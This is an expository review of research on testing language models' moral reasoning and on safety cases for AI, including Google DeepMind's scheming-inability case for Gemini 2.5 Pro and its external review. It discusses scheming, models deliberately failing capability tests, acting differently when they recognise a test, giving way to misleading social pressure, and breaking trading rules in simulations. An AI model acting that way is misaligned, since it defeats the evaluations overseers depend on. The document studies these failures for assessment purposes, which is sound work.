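Another difficulty is that, as Keswani and colleagues report, there is limited consensus on which kind of computational model best captures human moral judgement. They also cannot tell whether their participants were influenced by considerations they did not mention, so people's stated reasons raise the same doubts as an AI model's written reasoning. Defending the claim that an AI model decides as people do does not require a complete theory of moral judgement, though. Researchers can test both the person and the model on one claim at a time, such as whether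 having dependants matters but their number does not. Agreement on that claim supports predictions about how the model will treat dependants, but not waiting time.

A model might also reason differently from people and do better. Many people would prefer the linear model's decision to Maria's and give the kidney to the patient with five dependants. If later events show which decisions were right, as with sepsis, a hospital can choose the more accurate system however it works. Cousins and colleagues see more need for human-like reasoning in areas such as kidney allocation, where there is no agreed right answer to check against. A model that reasons in an unfamiliar way is not necessarily dangerous, but its developer needs some other reason to expect good decisions on untested cases, such as a mathematical proof like the one for the hospital trolley.

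The most serious objection is that a match on known cases may simply end, as Delphi's agreement with people largely did when other researchers wrote the cases for MoralExceptQA. An assessor can reduce this risk by choosing cases on which rival explanations of the model's behaviour disagree. Suppose she thinks the kidney adviser is equally likely to follow Maria's rule or the linear one, and that it gives the answer its rule implies 90% of the time. A thousand more pairs on which the two rules imply the same answer would leave her at 50%. A single case with five dependants, if the adviser chose as Maria would, would bring her to 90%:

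(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

This calculation assumes that the adviser follows one of the two rules. The adviser might instead follow a rule that Maria hasn't thought of, which gives the same answer as hers for the patient with five dependants but a different answer when all the dependants are adults.

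## Tests of moral reasoning in language models

A language model can agree with most people about a moral question because it has seen similar questions in training, or because it responds to what matters in the case. Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, drew this distinction in *Nature* in February 2026. They use "moral performance" for producing morally acceptable outputs and "moral competence" for producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, one of the group, told UAB Reporter that a model can perform well without understanding, and that he does not think current systems are morally competent.

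The group calls competence "key evidence for the safe deployment of AI systems" because it is probably the best sign that a model will keep performing well at scale. As in the argument from reasoning correspondence, there is little reason to trust a system with new cases if it got the tested ones right only by recall.

Moral competence is hard to test, partly because language models imitate moral reasoning well. Nothing in their design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in the text, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Models have also probably read the standard test questions and what experts wrote about them. Haas and colleagues therefore propose using unfamiliar questions, such as one in which artificial insemination makes a father his own child's half-brother.

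Moral reasoning is also hard to test because many considerations can bear on a case, and which ones do depends on the context. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but not if you are planning her surprise party. Norms also differ among cultures and fields of work, and no test can remove that difficulty. The group suggests that different cultures may need separate evaluations. A hospital has the same problem on a small scale when its staff disagree about whether a kidney patient's number of dependants should count.

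### Changing relevant and irrelevant details

A tester can find out which details affect a model's moral verdict by changing them one at a time. Suppose a man lies to his wife about where he was on Tuesday, and the model's verdict is that this was wrong. Changing Tuesday to Monday should not affect the verdict, but adding to the original case that the man was planning a surprise party should change it.

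A test needs both relevant and irrelevant changes. A program that condemns every lie will keep all its verdicts after irrelevant changes and reverse none after relevant ones. A program that answers at random will get about 50% right on each. Both programs average about 50%, so the tester should report the two results separately to show how they differ.

Someone has to decide beforehand which details are relevant, and the relevant changes must be large enough that nearly everyone would reverse the verdict. A model might also have memorised the surprise party because it is such a familiar excuse. Jin and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a rule against cannonballing.

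### 2,939 quarrels from Reddit

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested whether models' moral judgments shift when a story is changed in ways that should make no difference. The researchers collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, then used an AI model to produce nearly 30,000 altered versions. Two people checked 100 of these and agreed that all of them preserved the underlying conflict. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then judged who was at fault.

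| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same text again) | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| A trivial detail | 7.5% |
| A short remark suggesting blame or innocence | 10.8% |
| The story retold in neutral first person or third person | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The same instructions moved to another part of the prompt | 22.5% |
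| The model gave free advice, with no set verdicts to choose from | 55.0% |

Adding trivial details changed the models' verdicts no more often than asking again did. Retelling the story had a much larger effect. Some of that effect is defensible, because a careful adviser might reasonably treat a neutral account differently from someone's own version of a quarrel. The effect of moving the instructions is harder to defend, because their position cannot affect who was at fault.

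The 55% figure calls for some caution because another model inferred the verdicts from the free-text advice, and two people who did the same for a sample agreed on the exact category only 66% of the time. But they agreed 89% of the time on whether the advice blamed the narrator, and the difference between formats was large on that question. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when they had to choose a set verdict, but in only 9.2% when they could write freely. People who ask a chatbot for advice normally get free text, so a benchmark with set verdicts may make the model look much harsher than it is in use.

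Many of the unstable cases were hard. When a model first said that nobody was at fault, altering the story changed its verdict 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% when it had blamed the other person. In one post, a man whose girlfriend got anxious from caffeine had questioned her request for Earl Grey. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault, but three blamed him after the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here".

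Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models that reason at length before answering. These models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the task's format changed, so longer reasoning did not solve the problem.

### Pressure from experts and majorities

Users also argue with models. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) asked nine models two-choice questions, then told them, without giving a reason, that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. The factual questions came from tests of general knowledge and common misconceptions, and the moral ones from ETHICS.

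Under strong misleading pressure, the models changed an average of 31.8% of their correct factual answers and 37.1% of their correct moral ones. More capable models, measured by accuracy on the factual questions, kept more of their correct factual answers. GPT-4o changed 6.4% of them, compared with 67.9% for the small Llama-3.2-1B. There was no such trend on moral questions. GPT-4o changed 13.1% of its correct answers, slightly more than Llama-3.2-1B's 11.5%, while GPT-4o-mini changed 68.2%.

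Kim and Flanigan also applied pressure towards the right answer. On factual questions, the models gave way to this helpful pressure more often than to misleading pressure (40.2% against 31.8%). On moral questions, the two rates were almost the same (36.8% and 37.1%). Kim and Flanigan interpret this to mean that the models cannot tell good moral pressure from bad.

This interpretation is doubtful because the models' initial accuracy on the moral questions was 50.3%, about what a coin toss would give. All the pressure that counts in this experiment goes against the model's first answer, and it is "helpful" if that answer was wrong and "misleading" if it was right. If the first answers match the benchmark's only by luck, the two groups contain the same sort of questions, and the model will change its answer about equally often in both. Singh's largest model scored 78% on ETHICS before any moral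 training, so the low accuracy may be related to how Kim and Flanigan selected or converted the questions.

One check tested whether the models changed their answers simply because they were unsure. Among answers that a model had given a probability above 90%, misleading pressure overturned 41.2% of the moral ones and 19.3% of the factual ones. The check covered seven of the nine models, and it does not show that the confident moral answers were good ones. But it suggests that an unsupported claim about what experts think can easily change a model's moral verdict, even when the model appeared confident.

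Simple instructions did not help much. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the rate at which the models gave way on moral questions to about 51% for both kinds of pressure. Telling them to judge independently of other people's opinions lowered the rate to 16.3% for misleading pressure and 17.2% for helpful pressure. A hospital that used this instruction would get a model that was harder both to manipulate and to correct.

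### Finding the considerations that matter

Tests of verdicts cannot show at which point a model's reasoning went wrong. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, therefore scored five parts of moral reasoning separately:

- identifying the morally relevant features of a case
- judging how much each one matters
- explaining what reasons they give for or against an action
- combining them into a coherent judgement
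- recognising when more information is needed

Models generally did better than people without philosophy training on short scenarios like those in most benchmarks. But several models did worse than those people on scenarios that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details.

Nearly every detail in a typical benchmark dilemma is there for a reason, so the model has less work to do to find what matters. Real messages often mix important details with irrelevant ones. A patient may mention tightness in his chest halfway through a complaint about the hospital car park. Snoswell and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the Kilov study, have the same worry about evaluations that compare models with human judgements on carefully prepared cases. The fifth skill matters here too, because a triage adviser that can't tell what information is missing won't ask how long the tightness has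 lasted.

### The dispute over MoReBench

MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence* notes that benchmarks define moral competence differently and so reach different conclusions about models. MoReBench, which Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, shows how much those conclusions can depend on the definition. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) presents the benchmark as a way to test whether a model's decisions reflect coherent moral reasoning or only surface-level compliance.

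The benchmark has 1,000 dilemmas. For each one, philosophers wrote a rubric listing what a good analysis should do, such as consider a particular person's interests. The model being tested writes an analysis, and another AI model checks it against each criterion. Leading models satisfied only around 60 to 75% of the weighted criteria.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (June 2026), Zhu and Lazar replied that the philosophers and the models had done different tasks. The philosophers listed everything that might matter, while the models wrote answers, and a good answer leaves some of those things out. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write rubrics too, then checked how much of the philosophers' rubrics they covered. The results below come from 100 of the dilemmas.

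| Model | Score for its analysis | Human rubric content captured by its own rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The change of task from answering a question to writing a rubric matters because a rubric is supposed to be complete, so an omission from it is better evidence that the model missed something. If someone asks whether to report a colleague and the model's answer does not mention the colleague's children, the model may have missed them or may have given them little weight.

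Zhu and Lazar also found faults in the human rubrics. By their count, 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke MoReBench's requirement that criteria be general, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. The models' rubrics also included considerations that the philosophers had left out. Across 11 models, considerations found only in the model's rubric outnumbered those found only in the human one by 2.26 to 1.

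This is a good reason not to conclude that a model scoring 70% on MoReBench is ignorant of 30% of what matters. But the new task hardly distinguishes between strong and weak models. Mistral 7B, a small and fairly old model, captured more of the human content than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Either small models know nearly as much about morality as the best ones, or it is easy to write a long list of plausible considerations and the check credits such lists generously. Zhu and Lazar partly accept this limitation, saying that writing rubrics shows what a model knows, while an open answer shows whether it can organise that knowledge.

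Which score matters depends on the job. The 83 to 89% is somewhat reassuring for an ethics committee that wants a checklist before it discusses a case. Someone who asks a chatbot what to do gets an answer rather than a checklist, so the lower score better reflects that person's experience. A developer could have the model write a checklist first and then answer from it, but would have to test whether this improved the answers.

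### Defending a verdict and keeping to it

When a dilemma has no agreed right answer, testers can check whether a model can defend its answer. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, September 2026) tested nine models this way on 200 ambiguous dilemmas. A judge model identified the type of argument each model had used and asked the standard critical questions for that type. For an argument from consequences, one question might be how likely the consequences are. Two judge models then scored whether the replies were believable, relevant and sufficient.

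Most of the models did well. At least one part of the defence failed in 18.2% of the scored cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for about two-thirds of the failures. In most of these failures, the model weakened its position under questioning, which might be reasonable if the question was good. The model contradicted itself or abandoned its argument in only 2.1% of cases.

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, the same researchers (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) had tested the same nine models for consistency. They put each model in charge of simulated tasks where it could act or hold back, and where either choice was reasonably defensible. In one, a model monitoring a factory detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions are to wait for approval. In the others, the model has to decide whether to recommend a more expensive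 plan to a confused elderly customer, and whether to answer a customer's question about data privacy directly or send a link.

They wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. They also ran versions in which everyone involved agreed on one option. A consistent model should have four properties:

- **Stability:** Its choices do not depend on the wording.
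- **Monotonicity:** As the stakes rise, it may become more willing or less willing to act, but it does not go back and forth.
- **Decisiveness:** It nearly always makes the same choice in the same situation.
- **Pareto viability:** When everyone with a stake or authority prefers one option, it chooses that option.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the four property scores, so a zero on any property makes the overall score zero. The table compares the overall score with the results for defending a verdict. The last column gives the largest difference that wording alone made to how often a model acted, at a single level of seriousness.

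| Model | Defences with a failure | Average consistency score | Largest effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 0.53 | 97 points |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 0.73 | 55 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 0.61 | 75 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 0.66 | 86 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 0.61 | 77 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 0.75 | 88 points |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 0.67 | 46 points |
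| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 0.68 | 73 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 0.70 | 99 points |

GPT-5.4 gave the best defences of its verdicts, but its verdicts were the least consistent. Both are possible because a fluent model could choose opposite options for two wordings of the same question and defend each choice well. A committee that questioned the model about a single decision would probably be impressed, and couldn't tell that rewording the question might have reversed it.

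Henselmans and colleagues found a further reason not to rely on a model's justification for its verdict. They compared the reasoning before the verdict with the justification then given to the reader, in the eight models where this was possible. In every model, the two used different types of argument on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. The justifications appealed to consequences about twice as often as the earlier reasoning did.

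The models did better when the stakes changed. Of the 27 combinations of model and scenario, only five scored below 0.9 on monotonicity. In most combinations, then, the model responded to a relevant detail in an orderly way, or at least not erratically, though an irrelevant detail could still reverse its decision. Testers would have missed this difference if they had changed every detail at once.

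A high score does not show that a model's choices are good. Several smaller models scored close to 1 on the chemical leak by doing what the engineer asked, however serious the leak was. Libert and colleagues accept this because they wanted a minimum condition that people with different values could share. Their decisiveness measure is more debatable, because choosing at random can be fair when two options are equally defensible. Some people tossed a coin between kidney patients for this reason. Variation caused by wording is unfair, because it would give an advantage to the patient whose doctor writes in the right style.

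### Ranking moral wrongs

A model that weighs moral considerations should be able to rank them. If it rates harming someone as worse than cheating, and cheating as worse than disloyalty, it should rate harming someone as worse than disloyalty. This property is called transitivity. Wasson, Song and colleagues tested five models for it, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini and Grok, in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026).

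The researchers used short descriptions of people violating one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or not causing physical harm, and asked each model which of two violations was worse. They used six sets of descriptions, from more to less severe, and presented each set in two orders to five models, which gave 60 sets of choices. They read the probability of each choice directly from the model.

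In 36 of the 60 sets (60%), the choices fitted a single ranking when Wasson and colleagues counted only which option the model was more likely to choose. Only 8 sets (13%) did when the model had to follow the ranking at least 90% of the time. They also allowed for a model that switches between several rankings, but only 13 sets fitted that description.

The models gave consistent rankings in 60% of sets, far more than chance would produce. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and if each choice were equally likely to go either way, only about 0.24% of sets would give a consistent ranking (7! ÷ 2^21). The models' choices therefore had a good deal of structure, but much of it depended on the order of the two options, which should be irrelevant. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking or the way the choices failed to form one. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the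 worst violation, but as the second least bad when the order was reversed.

Averaging each model's choices over the 12 sets hid the differences between sets. It gave four of the five models a neat ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier study had put the same two at the top and bottom. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

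A small invented example shows how averaging can create an order that was never there:

| Judgement | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is worse than cheating | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Cheating is worse than disloyalty | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Harm is worse than disloyalty | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first set, the model usually judges harm worse than cheating, cheating worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than harm, so its judgments form a circle. In the second set, they form a circle in the opposite direction. The averages nevertheless give a consistent ranking of harm, then cheating, then disloyalty.

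Wasson and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning and took each choice from the first word fragment of the answer. Models that reason first may do better, so the result applies most directly to systems that answer at once. People are also sensitive to the order of options, but a hospital that compared only average rankings could conclude that a model shared its patients' values even if the model had no stable ranking.

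### Which uses the results support

The results best support having a model list considerations for people who will make the decision themselves. The MoReBench reply suggests that models are good at this, and people can ignore a poor suggestion. Models could also help by raising objections to a plan, since that does not require a stable verdict. The results give much less support to having a model tell individuals what they ought to do, because the advice may depend on how they describe the situation. The results also count against letting a model allocate kidneys by itself.

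A developer could reduce the problem by running each case several times, with different wordings and option orders, and passing it to a person if the verdicts differ. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results suggest that this would catch many unstable cases, because each model was more likely to change its verdict on an altered case if its verdicts had already varied across repeated runs of the original. Repeating the same wording would not be enough, because they estimate a 15 to 25% chance that an alteration would change the verdict even in cases where a model's verdicts hardly varied.

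None of these tests covers every current model. The newest model in the study of social pressure was GPT-4o, and none of the studies included GPT-6 Astra. Newer models may be more stable, but a developer who claims this should repeat the tests, because the 2026 models in the consistency study still changed their decisions when the wording changed.

The results also do not generalize far beyond the tested cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the privacy question, so a hospital could not infer much about kidney allocation from either score. It would need its own cases and an agreed list of which details should and should not affect the decision. If it tried 300 randomly chosen cases in several new wordings and no decision changed, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1% on the share of similar cases in which such rewording would change the decision. This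 would be useful evidence of stability, but the hospital would still have to vary the relevant details, including some beyond the usual range, such as a patient with five dependants.

The hospital would also have to test the model with the settings it planned to use. In a separate experiment on insider trading, Libert and colleagues changed only the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6.

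## Safety cases: combining evidence into one argument

A hospital considering the triage adviser might receive test scores, a pilot record, an outside tester's report and a study of the model's reasoning, and still not know whether the adviser is safe enough. A safety case is a written argument that sets out how this evidence fits together and what it leaves out.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts, including an objective and a scope. The objective is what the developer has to show, and the scope is the conditions under which the developer claims to have shown it. In their example, the objective is to show that a frontier model has less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The scope allows for limited later improvement to the model, and the developer must write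 a new case if the model improves beyond that limit.

The other two parts are evidence and the arguments that break the objective down into smaller claims. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is true or false, evidence as something that establishes facts, and an argument as the rule that connects them. For example, a test of 300,000 cases without a fatal error is evidence for the claim that the adviser makes a fatal error in at most one case in 100,000. The argument that connects them is the rule of three, provided that the cases are independent and typical of those in use.

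*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965. According to Buhl and colleagues, assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport traditionally meant following specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow the rules without assessing the safety of its whole system. With a safety case, the company must argue that its system is safe enough, but can choose how to make it so. The practice later spread to defence, aviation and driverless cars.

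### A short case for the triage adviser

Suppose the developer's objective is for the adviser to make at most 100 fatal errors in a year of 10 million uses, or one per 100,000 uses. The case covers only one year of use of the current version, with its filters on, by adults in one country who type in English. The developer makes four claims, all of which must hold. The evidence in the table is invented.

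| Claim | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| On ordinary test cases, the fatal error rate is at most one in 100,000 | 300,000 independent held-out cases with no fatal errors | Good, if the marking is reliable |
| The rate is no higher for ordinary patients in use | A pilot of 100,000 uses, with every patient followed up and no fatal errors | Partial, because the pilot rules out only rates above three in 100,000 |
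| The rate stays within the limit for patients who reword questions or look for weaknesses | The developer's worst-case evaluation, and a search by outside testers who had found 80% of the flaws planted in a practice version | Partial, because both searches may have missed something |
| The rate stays within the limit for kinds of patient absent from the tests and the pilot | A study showing that the adviser weighs common symptoms as physicians do | None for unfamiliar symptoms |

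The claim about unfamiliar patients remains unsupported. Evidence of reasoning correspondence could help support it, but the study covered only common symptoms such as chest pain. It gives little reason to expect good advice for a patient with a rare reaction to a new drug.

The developer could narrow the scope by having the adviser pass unfamiliar messages to a nurse. The developer would then need to support a different claim, that the adviser recognises unfamiliar messages. That claim is easier to test, though somebody still has to think of suitable messages. If a hospital used the adviser only to suggest leaflets, and so met the low-stakes condition, a much shorter case based mainly on average accuracy might be enough.

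### How doubt passes up the argument

Suppose the developer gathers more evidence, and an assessor becomes 95% sure of each of the four claims. If the claims are independent, the probability that all four hold is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81

The assessor should therefore be only about 81% sure that the argument succeeds. With 20 such claims, the figure would fall to 36%. To be 95% sure of an argument with four independent claims, she would need to be about 98.7% sure of each.

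In practice the four claims, each 95% likely to be true, are probably related. If they were always all true or all false, the argument would have a 95% chance of succeeding. If no two could be false at once, the four 5% risks would add up to 20%, leaving an 80% chance. The argument's chance of success is therefore between 80% and 95%, and assuming independence gives a figure near the bottom of that range.

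A shared weakness is usually bad news, because an assessor who discovers one has to lower her confidence in the claims themselves. Suppose she had overlooked a 10% chance that the adviser behaves differently when it recognises a test, which would make all four claims worthless. Her 81% confidence falls to 0.9 × 0.81, or about 73%.

Dependence weakens a safety case more when the developer relies on backups, which may all fail on the same hard case, as separately written programs can. Suppose a filter and a nurse each stop 95% of a certain kind of dangerous advice. Both will miss 0.25% of it if they fail independently, but 5% if the nurse misses exactly what the filter misses.

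If the claims together guarantee the objective, 81% is the least confidence the assessor should have that the adviser is safe enough. That confidence could be higher, because the adviser might meet its objective even if one of the claims is false, for instance if very few people try to manipulate it. If the developer forgot a whole group of patients, the claims don't guarantee the objective, so the 81% minimum doesn't hold.

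### DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Such a case could argue that safeguards would stop the model (a control argument) or that the model can be trusted. DeepMind made an inability argument, which means arguing that the model is not capable enough to do the harm:

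1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of itself and its surroundings that it can act on.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. It therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

This approach avoids the harder problem of proving what the model's goals are. For the second step, DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

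*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the case. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Each reviewer first read the case alone, so that they would not adopt each other's opinions. Two reviewers then took one branch of the argument each, listed the doubts that could defeat each step, and criticised each other's lists. The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original had not justified its conclusion.

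The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and for publishing its tests, but they had trouble working out what the argument covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" could have meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind's main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm, but the text was mostly about severe harm through scheming, and there DeepMind called the model "almost certainly incapable" of it. A reader who saw only the main claim might think the case also covered harm from honest mistakes.

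The reviewers also disputed the first step. DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers cited two accidents in which nobody needed stealth. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike software update crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty code. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and DeepMind could answer that accidents are weak evidence about deliberate sabotage. But CrowdStrike is a fair counterexample to the claim as DeepMind worded it.

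On the second step, the reviewers asked how far the test results generalise. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show these abilities in DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in use. The tests mostly examined the model by itself, but in use it might have tools, a memory and documents describing its surroundings. It might also have failed a test of awareness because it gave up too easily or was deliberately hiding what it could do.

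The number of tests was misleading too. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness required the model to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a settings file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Suppose an assessor starts out 50% confident that a model lacks awareness, and the model is twice as likely to fail each test if it lacks awareness as if it has it. Eleven independent failures would raise her confidence to 99.95% (2,048 to 1), but three would raise it only to 89% (8 to 1). The reviewers did not publish such figures because they considered the probabilities too subjective.

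The second step needs only "at least one" of its two claims to hold, so the argument survives if DeepMind is wrong about either stealth or awareness, but not both. DeepMind used the same kind of evidence for both claims, so a model that deliberately failed tests could undermine them together, just as a shared blind spot undermines the filter and the nurse.

DeepMind had listed several of these doubts itself, including the possibility of deliberate failure. The reviewers objected that it had neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why the risk was acceptable. They judged the case by the standard for a real deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. If it was research, the criticisms of its scope are less damaging, but a company that relied on the case would still have to answer them.

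DeepMind had also written the safety case for its own model, which the reviewers considered a source of bias. They still want developers to write their own safety cases and take responsibility for them, but with outsiders challenging them. One round of criticism took four person-months. A developer in a hurry to release a model may find even that much work hard to accept, and the reviewers did not test whether a faster review would work.

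### Safety cases for components

Most companies that use a frontier model did not build it. The developer of the triage adviser might buy access to another company's model and add medical instructions and filters. The developer then has to show that the whole product is safe while knowing little about the model, the most important part.

In an August 2026 paper, Barrett and colleagues, who include two of the DeepMind reviewers, tried out this situation with an imaginary company. RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people and wants to use Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Members of the research team played RobotCorp's safety experts and decision-maker, and tried to use DeepMind's case as part of RobotCorp's own.

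DeepMind's argument did not transfer well. It assumed Google's oversight of its own staff and systems, which a customer does not get with the model. The paper suggests that this made it an argument about control, although DeepMind had presented it as one about inability. RobotCorp also wanted to keep losses below $10 million, a hundredth of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. A sound argument that the model could not cause a billion-dollar disaster would not rule out a $50 million one.

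Barrett and colleagues conclude that customers would benefit from safety cases for the models they build on, and that frontier developers do not supply them. They based this on one role-played trial and one published case, and did not survey customers. But the gap is clear when compared with older industries, where suppliers of safety-critical parts state the conditions under which a part is safe and what the buyer must do to keep it safe. Barrett and colleagues ask AI developers to do the same, and to add the model's known failure modes and test results for a specific version.

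The version matters because, as Lee and colleagues point out, suppliers can update a model without the customer's control. The triage developer might finish its safety case in March and be running a different model in April. Unless the supplier gives notice of changes or keeps the old version available for a time, the developer cannot honestly limit its case to "the current version".

A supplier may also be unable to write a useful component case. An inability argument that didn't depend on anyone's oversight would suit customers well, but the authors expect such arguments to stop working for the most capable models. An argument that a model is safe everywhere because its goals are good would also suit them, but the authors know of none. Customers will probably have to build their own controls, which the RobotCorp team found difficult. The team changed the decision from deploying the coding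 agent to paying for further work on controls and evidence.

### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A hospital director could approve the triage adviser based on a 200-page safety case she has not understood. Barrett and colleagues argue that, in the past, a good safety case was enough to show that its writers understood the system. That is no longer a safe assumption, because developers work under time pressure and can have an AI system produce a coherent-looking document.

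They therefore propose two additions. The Understanding Basis is an extended safety case in which experts justify why the available understanding is sufficient for the decision. As part of this, they identify simplifications and explain why each is true enough. For example, the triage developer treats the fatal error rate as one fixed number, though it varies from patient to patient. This is acceptable as long as the mix of patients stays the same.

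The decision-maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement, claiming that she understands enough to make this particular decision. It covers the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why she faces this decision rather than some alternative. For each of these she has to show that she can:

- trace how the conclusion follows from the evidence
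- explain it in her own words
- predict what would happen if something changed
- challenge it with plausible objections
- say how it would have to be revised if an objection succeeded

An examiner might ask the director what would happen to the error rate if the health service began recommending the adviser to new parents. If she knew that the scope was limited to adults, she would answer that the safety case would no longer apply. Another proposed test is to give decision-makers a plausible but flawed argument written by an AI system and see whether they notice the flaw.

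The director does not have to understand everything herself. She may rely on a statistician for the rule of three, but she has to say so and explain why that trust is justified. She also lists what she does not understand and notes whether the decision depends on each item. If it doesn't, she can leave the gap. If it does, she must close the gap, find someone she has good reason to trust on the point, or decline to decide.

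The trial only partly supports this proposal. The team devised the tests of understanding, and writing the statements made members notice gaps in their own knowledge. But nobody has taken the tests yet, so there is no evidence that people who pass them make better decisions. The proposal also leaves open how far trust can extend in a large organisation, where a chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

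### Critics and their answers

Buhl and colleagues cite Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher, among the critics who warn that safety cases can give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write and review. One difficulty is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A team told to argue that the triage adviser is safe will naturally collect examples of its successes. Leveson suggests trying to show that the system is unsafe, and the DeepMind reviewers adopted her suggestion.

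Their review partly answers her criticism. Because DeepMind had written out its argument, outsiders could find the undefined terms and the near-identical tests, which would have been harder with a loose collection of results. But the review also somewhat supports her criticism, since DeepMind had listed serious doubts of its own and still concluded that the model was almost certainly incapable of the harm.

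Feakins and colleagues accept safety cases in principle but object that frontier AI researchers borrow the name from older industries without borrowing enough of the method. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that the tests before release are only one part of the argument for its safety. Safety cases for AI mostly focus on whether anyone can find something wrong with the finished model. If AI developers leave out the methods that made safety cases useful in other industries, they can't cite those industries' success as a reason to trust their own safety cases.

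Feakins and colleagues find other departures from established practice. In one published example, researchers attached evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument connecting the two. The DeepMind reviewers found the same fault in DeepMind's case. Feakins and colleagues also criticise how AI researchers identify hazards, because some consider only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. By that definition, a triage adviser that killed 100 people a year, one at a time, would not be a hazard.

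Buhl and colleagues had already accepted part of this in 2024. They describe a safety case as a document that the developer starts while designing the system and updates after release. For example, if the case relies on a filter blocking a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should keep measuring that share. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this discussion but consider it too brief, so the two groups disagree more about what AI developers do than about what a safety case should be.

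Lee and colleagues give a more basic reason for departing from traditional safety cases. Those suit systems that engineers build to a precise specification, whose possible failures they can list in advance, whereas developers of large AI models discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. This is a good reason to rely more heavily on tests of the finished model, but not to leave out decisions that developers control, such as which training data to remove. Feakins and colleagues accept that some traditional methods, including mathematical proofs about software, will probably not work well for large neural networks.

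The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases are bad for clear thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that he is describing "paper safety", in which a company writes the document to justify a decision it has already made. In their view, a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This describes the ideal fairly, but doesn't show how often companies achieve it.

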